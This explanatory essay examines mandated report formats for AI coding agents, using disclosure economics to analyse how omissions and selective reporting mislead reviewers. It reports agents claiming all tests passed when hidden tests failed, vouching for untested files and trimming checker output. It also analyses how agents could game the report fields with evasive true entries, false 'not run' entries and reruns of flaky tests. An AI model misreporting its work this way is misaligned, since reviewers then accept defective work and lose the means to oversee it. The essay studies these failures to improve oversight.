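# Mandated report formats that expose omissions by AI agents and assistants

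## What a required report format asks of an AI agent

A mandated report format is a fixed set of fields that an AI system must fill in every time it reports on its own work. One proposed format has four: what the system checked, what it did not verify, what failed, and which alternatives it discarded. This format was proposed because AI systems now carry out long tasks unsupervised, and the people who must accept or reject the results often have little to go on except the system's own account.

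An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions, whereas a chatbot only answers and waits. *Prompting*, OpenAI's guide to its coding agent Codex, describes the basic loop. The program calls the model, performs the actions that the model's output indicates, such as reading a file, editing it or calling another tool, and repeats this until the task is complete or the user cancels it. *Best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent Claude Code, says that users can watch the agent work, redirect it or step away entirely.

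While an agent runs, the software around it records each command, tool call and result in an execution log, which the agent does not write. At the end of a task, or of a stage in a long one, the agent writes a work report describing what it did and what the result is. The reviewer is whoever reads the report and decides what to do with the work, whether a developer, an automatic checking program or a second AI agent.

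The reviewer could read the log, but according to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), developers rarely follow each action. They hand a task over and come back to a report, which is often the only account they read before accepting the work. Product design also steers users towards the final report. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* includes an instruction for the model to treat its final answer as the user's first look at the work, because the interface collapses the earlier progress updates.

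An agent that reads another agent's report has even less information to work with. In Claude Code, a main session can pass work to subagents, which run separately and send back summaries. An agent that resumes a long task in a fresh session depends on what earlier sessions wrote down. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports and found that 37 percent contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning a statement that the records contradict or do not support. They point out that once such a claim has passed review, it may never be checked again, because whoever continues the work will read the report and not retrace the actions behind it.

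### A repaired payment module

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice. Its payment module sends each charge to an outside provider, and when the provider responds slowly, the module treats the request as lost and sends it again. A developer asks a coding agent to fix this and goes to lunch.

The agent first turns the repeat attempts off. That stops the double charge, but a dropped connection now loses the sale, so the agent undoes the change. It then attaches an idempotency key to each charge, a unique label by which the provider can recognise a repeat and ignore it. It runs the 42 unit tests for the module. These test small pieces of code on their own, and they use a mock, a stand-in program that imitates the provider. Of the 42, 41 pass. The other one, on the rounding of refunds, fails, and it fails on the old code too. The project also has an integration test, which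 sends a charge to the provider's real test server. The agent has no password for that server and skips the test. Then it writes:

> I fixed the double charge. Retries now carry an idempotency key, so the provider ignores the repeat. 41 payment tests pass. The public interface is unchanged.

Nothing here is an outright lie, and a busy developer would probably merge the change. If the agent had falsely written "all 42 payment tests pass", anyone could disprove it by opening the log. But the agent never sent the provider anything, so the records neither confirm nor refute "The provider ignores the repeat". In their coding, Yang and colleagues separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims whose scope or certainty goes beyond it, and note that a gap in support does not by itself make a claim false.

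"41 payment tests pass" is a true but misleading statement. The number is right. A reader will take it to mean that all the tests passed and that payments work, and neither follows. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, ran into a real case while testing how coding agents respond to a file of project rules. In 11 of its 36 steps with that file, Codex announced that it had finished and that every test passed, yet its code passed fewer than half of the tests that Dhuri had written and kept hidden from it. Codex's own tests did pass. It had added a requirement that the task did not contain, and its tests fitted that requirement. (The 11 steps come from only four small code projects, and later steps inherited earlier choices, so they say little about how often this happens.)

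An agent omits something when it leaves out information that it had in its records and that the reviewer would want to know. The summary has at least two serious omissions, the failing refund test and the skipped integration test. The abandoned attempt to turn retries off is arguably a third. If the agent had never come across the integration test, leaving it out would be ignorance rather than omission, although the reviewer still wouldn't know about the test.

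Silence means saying nothing about a matter. The line "Integration test not run, no password for the provider's server" does not count as silence, because it explicitly marks the test as not checked and gives the developer something to act on. The actual summary omits the integration test, so the developer has to guess whether it passed, failed, never ran or does not exist.

The skipped test in this invented case is realistic. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reports that in 75.3 percent of all failed runs in its tests, the agent had either left out a relevant check on the path a user would take or tested a helper, stub or proxy instead. Yang and colleagues describe a plugin that started in 19 milliseconds against a mock. The agent assured the user that it "should start normally", but the user's next attempt hung.

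### The four fields

The definitions need some care, because a loose definition gives the agent room to put a fact in no field at all.

"Checked" lists every check the agent ran on the final version of the work, each with its command, result and conditions. It is limited to the final version because agents go on editing after they test. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the output of a file that differed from every version it had run.

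Under "Not verified", the agent lists every task requirement, and every claim elsewhere in the report, that no entry under "checked" supports, and gives the reason for each. If the agent skipped a test, it lists what remains unknown as a result rather than the name of the test, because the reviewer needs to know what is still unconfirmed.

The "Failed" field lists every check that still fails on the final version and every step the agent attempted but could not complete. Failures that the agent repaired along the way stay in the log, because they would fill the field with typing errors. The agent should also mark whether it caused each failure or the failure was already there. Vercel, a web-hosting company that publishes a course on building coding agents, treats the instruction to make this distinction as the most important sentence in its model prompt.

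"Alternatives discarded" lists every approach and every interpretation of the request that the agent tried or considered and then dropped, with the reason. The log shows approaches that the agent tried, but may not show those it only considered.

For the payment module, each field could have a good entry or an evasive one:

| Field | Good entry | Evasive entry |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | Payment unit tests, final version, against a mock provider: 41 of 42 pass. | 41 payment tests pass. |
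| Not verified | That the real provider ignores a repeated charge. Skipped the integration test: no password for the test server. | Behaviour under unusual production conditions. |
| Failed | Refund-rounding test. It also fails on the old code. | No failures caused by this change. |
| Alternatives discarded | Turning retries off (tried it): a dropped connection then loses the sale. | Simpler approaches, as less robust. |

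Every evasive entry in the table is true. "No failures caused by this change" is even precise, but a developer who reads it won't learn that refunds have a rounding problem.

### Who tells agents what to report

Most of the current guidance is advice to users, and it covers reporting checks much better than reporting gaps. OpenAI's *Workflows* suggests that a developer with a standard set of checks ask Codex to run them after a bug fix and "report the commands and results." Anthropic similarly advises users to have Claude show evidence, such as test output, a command with what it returned, or a screenshot, and not merely assert success. Provencher, in *OpenAI 官方 Prompt 指南*, a bilingual edition of OpenAI's prompting guide, comes closer to a "not verified" field. For important work, he suggests asking for a final check, for instance one that flags whatever the model could not verify. Discarded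 alternatives get the least attention. The closest guidance is a line in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 prompts that tells the model to flag any assumptions or decisions it makes.

Some reporting instructions are built into the products, where most users never see them. According to a copy of Codex's built-in prompt published by Tech Dev Notes, an agent that finds nothing in a code review should say so explicitly and mention any remaining risks or gaps in testing. *PhysCodeGym* (2026) compares instructions captured from particular versions of Claude Code and Codex. The Claude Code instructions stressed faithful reporting of failed tests and skipped steps, while the Codex instructions stressed running tests proactively.

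Software projects add their own rules. Many teams put an instruction file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the project's repository (the shared store of its code and history), and the agent loads this file when it starts. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends that the file cover what "done" means and how to verify work. In the repositories for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, OpenAI requires a verification routine whenever runtime code, tests or build behaviour change, and a separate routine for drafting the summary once substantial work is ready for review.

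Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* includes a sample instruction block that requires the agent to run the build, the tests and the style checker, and paste the output, before reporting any task complete. The output also stays in the session transcript and in the check record attached to the proposed change, where the reviewer and any later auditor can see it. Mintlify's *Verification before completion*, a community-written instruction, lists the evidence required for each kind of claim. "Tests pass" must be backed by test output with zero failures. A claim that an agent has finished must be backed by a record of the changed files, and the agent's own report of "success" does not count.

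The closest thing to a true mandated format is for an agent that checks another agent's work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) prescribes a machine-readable verdict in which the checker records, for each requirement, the probe it ran, what the probe showed, and whether the work meets the requirement. If the checker cannot run the decisive test, it must report "unverified", say what it could not verify and why, and never assume that the untested part works. But the verdict allows only yes or no for each requirement, so a requirement that the work fails and one that nobody could test are both marked "not met". Readers can tell them apart only if the checker explains the difference in its evidence.

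All of these are private rules that a vendor or project team wrote and can change at will. Yang and colleagues' description of current guidance on agents' reports cites developers' documentation, not a law or technical standard. The rules are also fairly weak. Anthropic calls CLAUDE.md instructions advisory, and Dhuri, who gave four agents the same 278-word rules file, concluded that the file acted as advice. Anthropic contrasts instruction files with hooks, small scripts that run automatically at set points. A hook can stop a session from ending until a check passes, although Claude Code overrides it after eight consecutive blocks. A team could in principle use a hook to reject any report with an empty field, but the script could confirm only that the field contains text, not that the text is any good.

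### Two answers

People disagree about whether four required fields would help the developer in the payment case, and both sides have a decent argument.

Required fields can make omissions informative. In the free-form summary, the missing integration test has several innocent explanations. Once the agent must list everything it did not verify, leaving the test out amounts to claiming that nothing is missing. A developer who then finds the skipped test in the log has caught a false report rather than just a short one. Even a developer who never opens the log can be wary of an empty "not verified" field, since few repairs are completely verified. The format would then work even if the agent had no goodwill, as long as readers know which fields should have something in them. Admissions also seem to be reliable. In AgentSWE, none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure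 conflicted with the record, while all nine reports that did conflict with it asserted completion, though these numbers are small. Yang and colleagues similarly propose that a claim of completion should name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. They say nobody has yet tested how this affects readers' decisions.

The other answer is that a required format only moves the selection into the entries. Any format leaves the agent some discretion over what to enter and how precisely, and the evasive column of the table shows how an agent could use it. Pasted evidence helps less than one would hope. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, the agent ran a code checker, kept only the summary line of its output, which gave the number of files and ended "No fixes applied", and told the user that everything was clean. The line was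 genuine and showed that the checker had run, but not that it had found no problems. A later check found a formatting error.

A required field can also lead an agent to list unimportant items. Anthropic warns that a reviewing agent told to look for gaps tends to report some, however good the work is. Similarly, an agent that must fill in "not verified" might list the integration test it didn't run among a dozen remote possibilities. This is over-hedging, or marking so much as uncertain that the reviewer can't tell which doubts matter. The form could even do harm if a developer who would have questioned a four-sentence summary approves four completed fields because they look thorough.

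The two answers can both be right, about different fields. If the agent leaves the refund test out of "failed", the developer can find it in a minute by searching the log for failing tests. Omissions from "not verified" are harder to find, because no log lists everything someone should have tested in a payment module. The integration test is a file in the repository, so the developer can at least discover that the report omits it. If the project had never had an integration test, the evasive entry about unusual production conditions would be very hard to fault.

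## Theory: when a required field makes silence informative

The argument that a required field makes omissions informative depends on what a reader should conclude when something is missing from a report. Economists studied this question around 1980, using salesmen as their example. Their first result suggests that required fields are unnecessary, so the case for them depends on the reasons why that result fails.

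### Unraveling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells apples by the box. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may print the exact number on the label, print something vaguer such as "at least three apples", or leave the label off, but he may not print anything false. If he leaves the label off, a buyer can reason that a seller with any apples would have done better by printing a number, so the box must be empty. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have claimed seven.

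The argument also works starting with the fullest boxes. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and buyers at first pay for 50 apples, the average, when a box has no label. Every seller with more than 50 then gains by labelling. The boxes without labels now hold 0 to 50 apples, 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 start labelling too. The average drops to 12.5, and this continues until only the empty boxes lack a label. Economists call this unraveling. Sceptical readers, who take silence as bad news, force senders to disclose everything.

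Grossman's proof does not need the rounds. Suppose two sellers whose products differ in quality made the same disclosure. Buyers could not tell them apart and would pay a price between the two products' values. The better seller would get less than he could by stating his exact quality, which he is always free to do. So no two qualities can share a disclosure, and the buyer always learns the truth. Buyers only have to work out which kind of seller would have kept quiet. They need no past experience with the seller, so in principle the argument covers a newly released coding agent.

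Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, extended the result to a salesman who has many pieces of data about his product and may hide any of them but may not misreport them. The salesman could always show all the data, so whatever he does show must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as the full data would. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either. The buyer therefore ends up with the estimate that the full data would have given. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism". A buyer of this kind who read "41 payment tests pass" in the earlier example would conclude that every other payment test had failed. If he knew that the module has 42 tests and that the agent ran them all, he would be right.

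Grossman asked whether a law requiring disclosure adds anything to a law against lying. In his market it adds nothing, because sellers who cannot lie end up disclosing everything. A mandated report format is a disclosure rule, so if coding agents were like Grossman's sellers, the format would add nothing to a ban on false statements.

### Four conditions

Unraveling needs all of the following:

1. **The reader can verify the statements.** Grossman's main result covers claims that anyone can check afterwards at no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world does not qualify, since nobody could settle what "best" means.
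2. **The reader knows that the sender has the information.** The apple buyers know that the seller has counted. Milgrom points out that his own model goes further, because it lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."
3. **Disclosure is free.** Grossman's example of a failure is again a doctor, who could explain his contribution to ulcer research only by putting the patient through years of medical training.
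4. **The reader is sceptical.** Buyers must assume the worst that fits the label, and they must know what the worst is. In the apple market everyone agrees that more apples are better.

The execution log lets a reviewer verify much of what a coding agent reports. In disclosure theory, the means of verification usually lies outside the formal model. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives an audit as an example of what keeps a firm's disclosures truthful. A later section covers experiments with people that test whether real readers are sceptical.

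Free disclosure also fails because an agent can write a long report with little effort, but the developer has limited time to read it. Milgrom also analysed a salesman who has more items of information than the buyer can take in. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This still tells the buyer something when results are graded, but almost nothing when tests only pass or fail, because every result shown is a pass and the hidden ones could be passes or failures. For example, a summary that lists five passing checks is consistent with no failures or with fifty.

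The second condition fails. The developer in the payment example can't tell whether the agent has a result for the integration test, and if he doesn't know the test exists, he won't notice the agent's silence about it. Milgrom saw that this was the weak point and suggested, but did not pursue, a model in which the buyer cannot verify how many pieces of data the salesman has. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, considered an arbitrator who can verify the evidence that a plaintiff and a defendant submit but not how much they know. Shin concludes that the unraveling argument then "has no force".

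### Nothing to report, or nothing reported

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. He answered that investors are never sure the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the same idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. A manager with bad news can therefore say nothing and look just like a manager with no news. Economists call it pooling when different situations produce the same message, so the reader can't tell them apart.

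The effect is easy to calculate for an agent. Suppose that 30 percent of an agent's repairs contain a certain defect, and that a perfect test for it exists, one that fails whenever the defect is there and passes whenever it isn't. The agent runs the test 60 percent of the time, and whether it does so has nothing to do with the defect. In its report it mentions a pass and leaves out a failure. Out of 100 repairs, this gives:

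| What the agent did | Repairs | With the defect | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the test, which passed | 42 | 0 | "The test passes" |
| Ran the test, which failed | 18 | 18 | Nothing |
| Did not run the test | 40 | 12 | Nothing |

The agent is silent in the last two rows, which cover 58 of the 100 repairs, so the probability of silence is 0.58. All 30 defective repairs are among those 58, so the probability of a defect given silence is 0.30/0.58, or about 0.52. A naive reader, who takes silence to mean that the agent didn't run the test, still estimates the probability of a defect at 0.30.

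A required field helps even a sceptical reader, who estimates the defect rate among the 58 silent repairs correctly but cannot tell which failed the test and which were never tested. Suppose a developer accepts any repair whose chance of a defect is below 0.4. If he is naive, he accepts all 58, expecting about 17 defects and getting 30. If he is sceptical, he sends all 58 back, although 28 are sound. Now suppose the report must truthfully mark this test as "passed", "failed" or "not run". "Not run" is a reason code, a standard entry that explains why a field has no result. The probability of a defect is 0 for a repair marked "passed", 1 for "failed" and 0.30 for "not run". The developer can then send back the 18 failures and run the test on the other 40.

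How suspicious he should be depends on how often the agent tests. If *d* is the share of repairs with the defect and *p* the chance that the agent runs the test, then the chance of a defect given silence is *d* / (1 − *p*(1 − *d*)). With *d* at 0.3, it rises like this:

| Chance that the agent runs the test | Chance of a defect given silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
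| 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, as in Grossman and Milgrom's models, silence proves that the agent is withholding the worst possible result, while in the top row silence means nothing. Silence is therefore stronger evidence of a problem when it comes from a thorough agent than from a careless one. A developer who has just switched agents doesn't know the new agent's testing habits, so he can't tell which row applies.

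This calculation requires only that the agent's reports follow the pattern, whatever the motive. Unraveling is more demanding because the sender has to respond to the reader's suspicion. A salesman who sees that customers distrust an unlabelled box will start labelling, but a coding agent will probably go on writing the same kind of summary until somebody changes its instructions or training. Its reports therefore might not unravel even under perfect conditions.

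Unlike a manager, a coding agent can often prove that it lacks information. In the table, the developer cannot tell the 40 untested repairs from the 18 failures, so he puts the chance of a defect in an untested repair at 0.52 when it is really 0.30. If an agent could prove that it had not run the test, it would do better to say so. Only agents whose tests had failed would then stay silent, and silence would again mean a certain defect. A manager cannot offer such proof. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) sets out the usual assumption that a seller who has received no information cannot credibly show that he hasn't. For a coding agent, the proof is often simple because a search of the log will show whether it ran the test. The reviewer could therefore check an answer of "not run" against the log or another independent record.

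Even without a log, bad news that comes out another way can reveal that someone withheld it. Jung and Kwon consider investors who learn of bad news independently, after which the managers disclose that things are not as bad as feared. The managers must already have known something. Similarly, if a developer found the refund bug and asked about it, and the agent answered at once, without running anything new, that the bug affects only the rounding, the agent must already have known about the bug.

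### Seven passes out of how many?

Real reports cover more than one test. *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (Shin, 2003) models a manager who knows how only some of a firm's projects have turned out, and *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin, 2006) restates the model. The firm has *N* projects, each of which succeeds with probability *r*. By the time of the report, the manager has learned the outcome of each project with probability *θ*. He can disclose any outcomes he knows to the market, but he cannot invent any.

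Shin first shows that full disclosure cannot last. If the market believed that the manager was disclosing everything, it would treat every project he left out as undecided, with the usual chance of success. The manager could then raise the share price by leaving out the failures. In the natural equilibrium, the manager discloses every success and no failures, which Shin calls the "sanitization strategy". The market expects this, so it lowers its estimate of the chance that an unmentioned project succeeds from *r* to (*r* − *θr*)/(1 − *θr*).

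Shin's model with one project gives the calculation for a single check, where *r* is the chance that the check would pass and *θ* is the chance that the agent ran it. If *r* is 0.7 and *θ* is 0.6, the formula gives 0.28/0.58, or 0.48, which leaves a 0.52 chance of a defect.

Suppose an agent reports seven passing checks. If the developer knows that the agent ran ten, he knows that three failed. If he knows only that ten checks exist and that the agent runs each with probability 0.6, then for each of the three missing checks there is a 0.52 chance that the code has a defect the check would catch. The chance that there is no such defect for any of the three is about 0.11.

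If the developer doesn't know how many checks the agent ran, his reading of "seven passes" depends on his other assumptions. Suppose the agent ran either seven checks or ten, and both seem equally likely beforehand. If checks pass 70 percent of the time, the probability of seven passes is 0.08 with seven checks and 0.27 with ten. The developer should then put the odds at about three to one that the agent ran ten checks and left out three failures. If checks pass 90 percent of the time, the odds are more than eight to one that the agent ran only seven. The report is identical in both cases, so scepticism doesn't help the developer unless he already has a good idea of the pass rate.

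A field that states the total removes this problem. "Ten run, seven passed" gives three failures by subtraction, even if the agent names none of them. To hide a failure, the agent would have to misstate the total as well, and the log contains the real one. The total also adds little for a busy developer to read. The earlier example of a good entry, "41 of 42 pass", has only one more number than "41 payment tests pass".

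One total is not quite enough. If the agent reports "seven run, seven passed" and the project has ten checks, the developer also needs the number that exist in order to see that three were never run. With both totals he can work out the passes, the failures and the gaps. The payment module has 42 unit tests and one integration test, 43 altogether, so an agent that gave both totals would have to account for the integration test too. (What should count as a check in the first place is a harder question, and it leaves the agent some discretion.)

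Some results are a matter of degree, and a count is the wrong total for these. *News Management and the Value of Firms* (Shin, 1994) models a manager who never lies but chooses which news to release. *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) works through that model for a firm with six possible values, where the manager may learn, for each value, whether the firm is worth at least that much. Load testing works the same way. Suppose the payment module can handle a maximum of 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 or 600 charges a minute, all equally likely. The agent tests each level above 100 with probability 0.6 and reports only the highest level that the module passed, which in this case is "handles 300 charges a minute".

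A naive reader takes this to mean that the agent learned nothing about higher levels, so the limit could equally be 300, 400, 500 or 600, which makes 450 on average. But if the limit were 600, the agent would report 300 only if it had skipped the tests at 400, 500 and 600, and the chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064. Weighting the four possibilities in this way gives a 0.62 chance that the limit is 300, compared with 0.25 for the naive reader, and an average of about 356. Here the scepticism applies to something the agent did report. A field for the levels the agent tried and the result at each would again remove the need to guess. For example, if the module passed at 300 and failed at 500, its limit is 300 or 400.

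Jiang also relates the model to the older results. As *θ* approaches 1, the manager is almost sure to be informed and the market assumes the worst, as in Grossman and Milgrom. As *θ* approaches 0, the market takes the statement at face value.

### From an omission to a false statement

The agent's payment summary left out the failing refund test, though every sentence in it was true. Under the mandated format, that test belongs in the "failed" field. If the agent enters "none", the entry is false, and if it leaves the field blank, readers can see that it broke the format. The required field thus turns an omission into a false statement, which in Grossman's terms brings a failure to disclose under the law against lying.

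A required field makes the reviewer's job easier, because an entry of "none" only has to be compared with the log, which a simple program can do. Finding an omission in free text requires judging what the reader would have wanted to know, and people can disagree about that.

The conversion is worth something only if false statements can be caught or cost the sender something. Take the three-valued field again, and suppose nobody ever compares it with the log. An agent whose test failed could enter "not run" instead. If half of the 18 failures went that way, the "not run" group would contain 49 repairs with 21 defects, and the chance of a defect in it would be 0.43. If all 18 did, it would contain 58 repairs with 30 defects. That is 0.52, exactly the figure for silence. The developer would have a neatly completed field and would know no more than before. Outright false passes would do more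 damage, because he would accept them without another look. (Entries that are evasive without being false are the subject of the next section.)

Dye's 2015 model helps show how likely detection must be to deter a false entry. The seller in the model has a duty to disclose but decides for himself whether to comply, as does an agent under a mandated format. If he withholds bad news, buyers overpay. An investigator then discovers this with probability *q*, and the seller pays damages of *β* times the overpayment. When the seller keeps the original price, his expected gain from withholding is the overpayment times (1 − *qβ*), which is positive whenever *qβ* is below 1, whatever the size of the overpayment. Dye finds that below this threshold the seller makes the same choice as one who ignores the damages. If the investigator catches one case in ten, damages of five times the overpayment don't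 affect that choice. They would have to exceed ten times the overpayment.

Dye also finds that, under a wide range of conditions, higher damages make the seller disclose less often. Buyers in the model receive the damages, so they have less to fear from an undisclosed problem and will pay more for an asset sold without disclosure. This result probably doesn't apply to agents, as long as the penalty for a false entry does not compensate the developer.

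An agent pays no damages, so it has to be penalized in another way, and the simplest is to reject its report. If a program compares every entry with the log and returns any report that conflicts with it, the agent gains nothing from a false entry, and the extra round of work counts against it. In Dye's terms, *q* is then close to 1, and even a mild penalty is enough. If a developer instead opens the log for one report in twenty, *q* is 0.05, and it is hard to think of a penalty he could impose on an agent that would make up for that. The model's developer could do more by scoring reports against logs during training.

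An agent's training might also deter it from lying. If training has discouraged false statements more strongly than omissions, the agent will be less willing to write a false "none" in a field than to leave the refund test out of a paragraph. A required field would then improve reports even if nobody checked them. Finding out whether real models behave this way requires experiments, not just theory.

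The format cannot turn every omission into a false statement. The log can contradict "Failed: none" or "not run", but it contains little to compare with an entry under "not verified". The format should therefore include fields for specific checks and totals wherever possible.

### What the agent chooses to find out

So far the chance of running the test has stayed at 0.6 whatever the format requires. But the agent decides which tests to run, and a required field can affect that decision. Suppose that every entry is truthful and that the developer, as before, accepts any repair with a chance of a defect below 0.4. An agent that always runs the test gets 70 repairs out of 100 accepted, because the other 30 fail. An agent that never runs it enters "not run" every time and gets all 100 accepted, because the chance of a defect stays at 0.30. If developers' approval shapes the agent's behaviour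 through training, the agent would learn to test less, even though its reports are truthful. If the developer's threshold were 0.2, the agent would learn to test more, since only repairs marked "passed" would be accepted. So the field works as intended only if "not run" has consequences, for example that the developer runs the test himself or sends the repair back.

Escudé (2026) studied this problem in general in *Covert learning and disclosure*. For example, suppose a sender and a receiver both start out believing that the chance of a good state is 25 percent. The sender investigates in private, as thoroughly as she likes and at no cost. She can then send a certificate only if she has found that the chance is at least 50 percent. She earns 1 if the receiver ends up putting the chance at 40 percent or more, and 3 if the receiver puts it at 80 percent or more.

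The sender would like the certificate to stand for 80 percent. But if the receiver read it that way, she could investigate a little less strictly and send the certificate more often without anyone noticing. So the receiver reads it as 50 percent, the lowest meaning it can have. As in Grossman's market, the receiver learns everything the sender found out, but the sender has deliberately avoided finding out much.

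For an agent, the certificate is an entry such as "tests pass". On this reasoning, the entry will come to mean only the weakest testing that allows the agent to write it, like the payment tests that ran against a mock provider. More demanding entries help, and in Escudé's example they help the sender too. If she can also send a certificate that requires 90 percent, she investigates until she can use it, and her expected earnings rise from 0.5 to about 0.83. The receiver does best when only conclusive evidence counts, because the sender then investigates fully and reveals what she finds.

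That would be a reason for a strict "checked" field, in which an agent may enter "passed" only for a decisive test on the final version, under stated conditions. In Escudé's model, however, the sender can investigate anything for free. The agent in the payment example had no password for the provider's test server, so even with a stricter field its truthful entry would still be "not run". The developer would have to run the integration test himself or give the agent the password.

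## Theory: how selection moves into the answers

If an agent enters "not run" for every failed test and nobody compares the entries to the log, the developer faces the same 0.52 chance of a defect as if the agent had stayed silent. Failed and skipped tests are now pooled under "not run" instead of under silence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who passes off bad findings as inconclusive, which works only because his research sometimes is inconclusive. Likewise, "not run" can hide failures only as long as agents do sometimes skip the test.

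A false "not run" entry at least conflicts with the log. But an agent can also fill in the payment report without writing anything false, and a program that compares entries with the log would accept it.

### True entries that tell the developer little

Under "failed", the agent could describe the refund test as "an existing issue in a related area", which doesn't tell the developer that customers' money is involved. A vague label does no harm in Grossman's apple market, because buyers read "at least six" as six, but "an issue in a related area" has no agreed worst meaning. A rule that every entry must name a test, command or file, with the result, would prevent this vagueness. The rule suits problems that already have names, but an agent that followed it strictly would have nowhere to put the worry that the provider might forget idempotency keys after a day, which no test or file covers.

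Demanding precision may also encourage withholding. In *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Cianciaruso asked how precise accounting measurements should be when managers can hide the results. They found that imprecision can reduce withholding, but in their basic model it never raises the firm's value and may lower it. By analogy, a team that lets agents report less precisely might hear about more problems but understand each one less well.

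Coarse scope is harder to spot, because the entry sounds definite. Under "checked", the agent could write "Tests for this change: passed." The refund test fails on the old code too, so the agent can claim that it isn't a test for this change. In effect, the agent has chosen which tests count after seeing the results. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers who can pay for a test of their product and disclose the result. When the sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. For a software project, that could mean a list of checks, with totals, that someone sets before the agent starts. Somebody then has to keep the list up to date, and running all of it for a one-line change may take hours on a large project. The list also won't include a new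 test that only this change needs.

The agent can also select among several runs of one test. If a bug makes a test fail half the time, an agent that runs it five times has a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one pass, and can then truthfully report "passed". Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, model a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, but can then run more in private and show only the outcomes he likes. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender stands to gain from choosing among them, the sender does worse than if he could bind himself to the first. The agent can remedy this with little effort by stating how many times it ran the check on the final version and how many of the runs passed.

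Suppose the agent considered asking the provider, before each retry, whether the first charge went through, but dropped the idea because it needed more code. Under "alternatives discarded", it instead lists "Rewriting the payment module: too risky" and "Leaving retries as they are: does not fix the bug". Nobody would have chosen either, so the actual repair looks like the only sensible option. A team could require every listed alternative to have left a trace in the log, such as an edit that the agent undid. That would keep the attempt to turn retries off but exclude the idea of asking the provider, which the developer would most like to hear about. An agent could also briefly try a bad idea just to have something to list. The team could instead require the agent to say what each alternative would have done better than the chosen repair. This is harder to do for a straw man, but an agent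 can nearly always invent some advantage.

Over-hedging occurs mostly under "not verified", as in this entry: "Behaviour with the real provider, under heavy load, in other currencies, during clock changes, and with future versions of the provider's interface." The list more or less includes the integration test. Over-hedging makes each mark of doubt less informative. Suppose 30 percent of repairs have defects, and the agent marks all of these as doubtful, along with some of the sound ones. If it marks a tenth of the sound repairs, a marked repair has a 0.81 chance of being defective. If it marks half, the chance is 0.46. If it marks them all, the chance is 0.30, which the developer knew before opening the report.

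Agents have a reason to over-hedge if reviewers penalise missing doubts and ignore superfluous ones. Suppose an agent loses 9 points for leaving out a doubt that turns out to be justified. If extra entries lose no points, it should list every doubt that has any chance of being justified. Deducting 0.9 points per entry, to represent the reader's time, makes it worth listing only doubts with more than a 10 percent chance. The deduction gives the developer a shorter list, but it also leaves out a 5 percent chance of charging customers twice, which he would surely want to know about. A gentler rule is that each entry must name the task requirement at stake and the check that would settle the doubt, with a reason code such as "no access" or "no test exists". This rule would exclude an entry like "Future versions of the provider's interface", since no requirement mentions them.

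An agent can bury a serious failure among minor ones, just as it can a serious doubt. A "failed" field that lists nine style warnings, two notices about outdated packages and the refund test is complete and correct, but a busy developer may not get to the refund test. A cap of, say, three entries, with the most serious first and a count of the rest, would make the field quicker to read. But if the agent judges which three are most serious, the cap gives it an excuse for leaving things out.

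### Who chooses the evidence

Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, asked how much freedom to give someone who can prove only part of what they know. In the model, as Antic and Chakraborty (2022) summarise it in *Selected Facts*, the sender has several pieces of evidence, each favourable or unfavourable, and can show only one. The sender wants the reader to think many of them are favourable. Fishman and Hagerty prove that, under certain circumstances, rules that limit the sender's choice make disclosure more informative and lead to better decisions.

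For example, suppose a project has five checks and the developer has time to read one result. Half of all repairs are good and pass each check with probability 0.9, and the rest are poor and pass each with probability 0.5. If the agent chooses which result to show, it can show a pass for almost every good repair and for 97 percent of poor ones. A developer who merges whenever he sees a pass will then judge about 52 repairs in 100 correctly, barely better than chance. If he instead names the check in advance, he still reads only one result but judges 70 in 100 correctly.

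The reader can do better still by fixing the order of the evidence, even arbitrarily. If the sender shows the third item, the reader concludes that the first two were unfavourable. In the example, the chance that a repair is good is 0.64 if the agent shows the first check, 0.26 if it shows the second and 0.07 if it shows the third. Showing a later check lowers the reader's estimate, so the agent shows the first one that passed. For the payment module, the order might be the integration test, the refund tests and the tests of repeated charges. An agent that reports only on repeated charges then reveals that the integration and refund tests did not pass or did not run.

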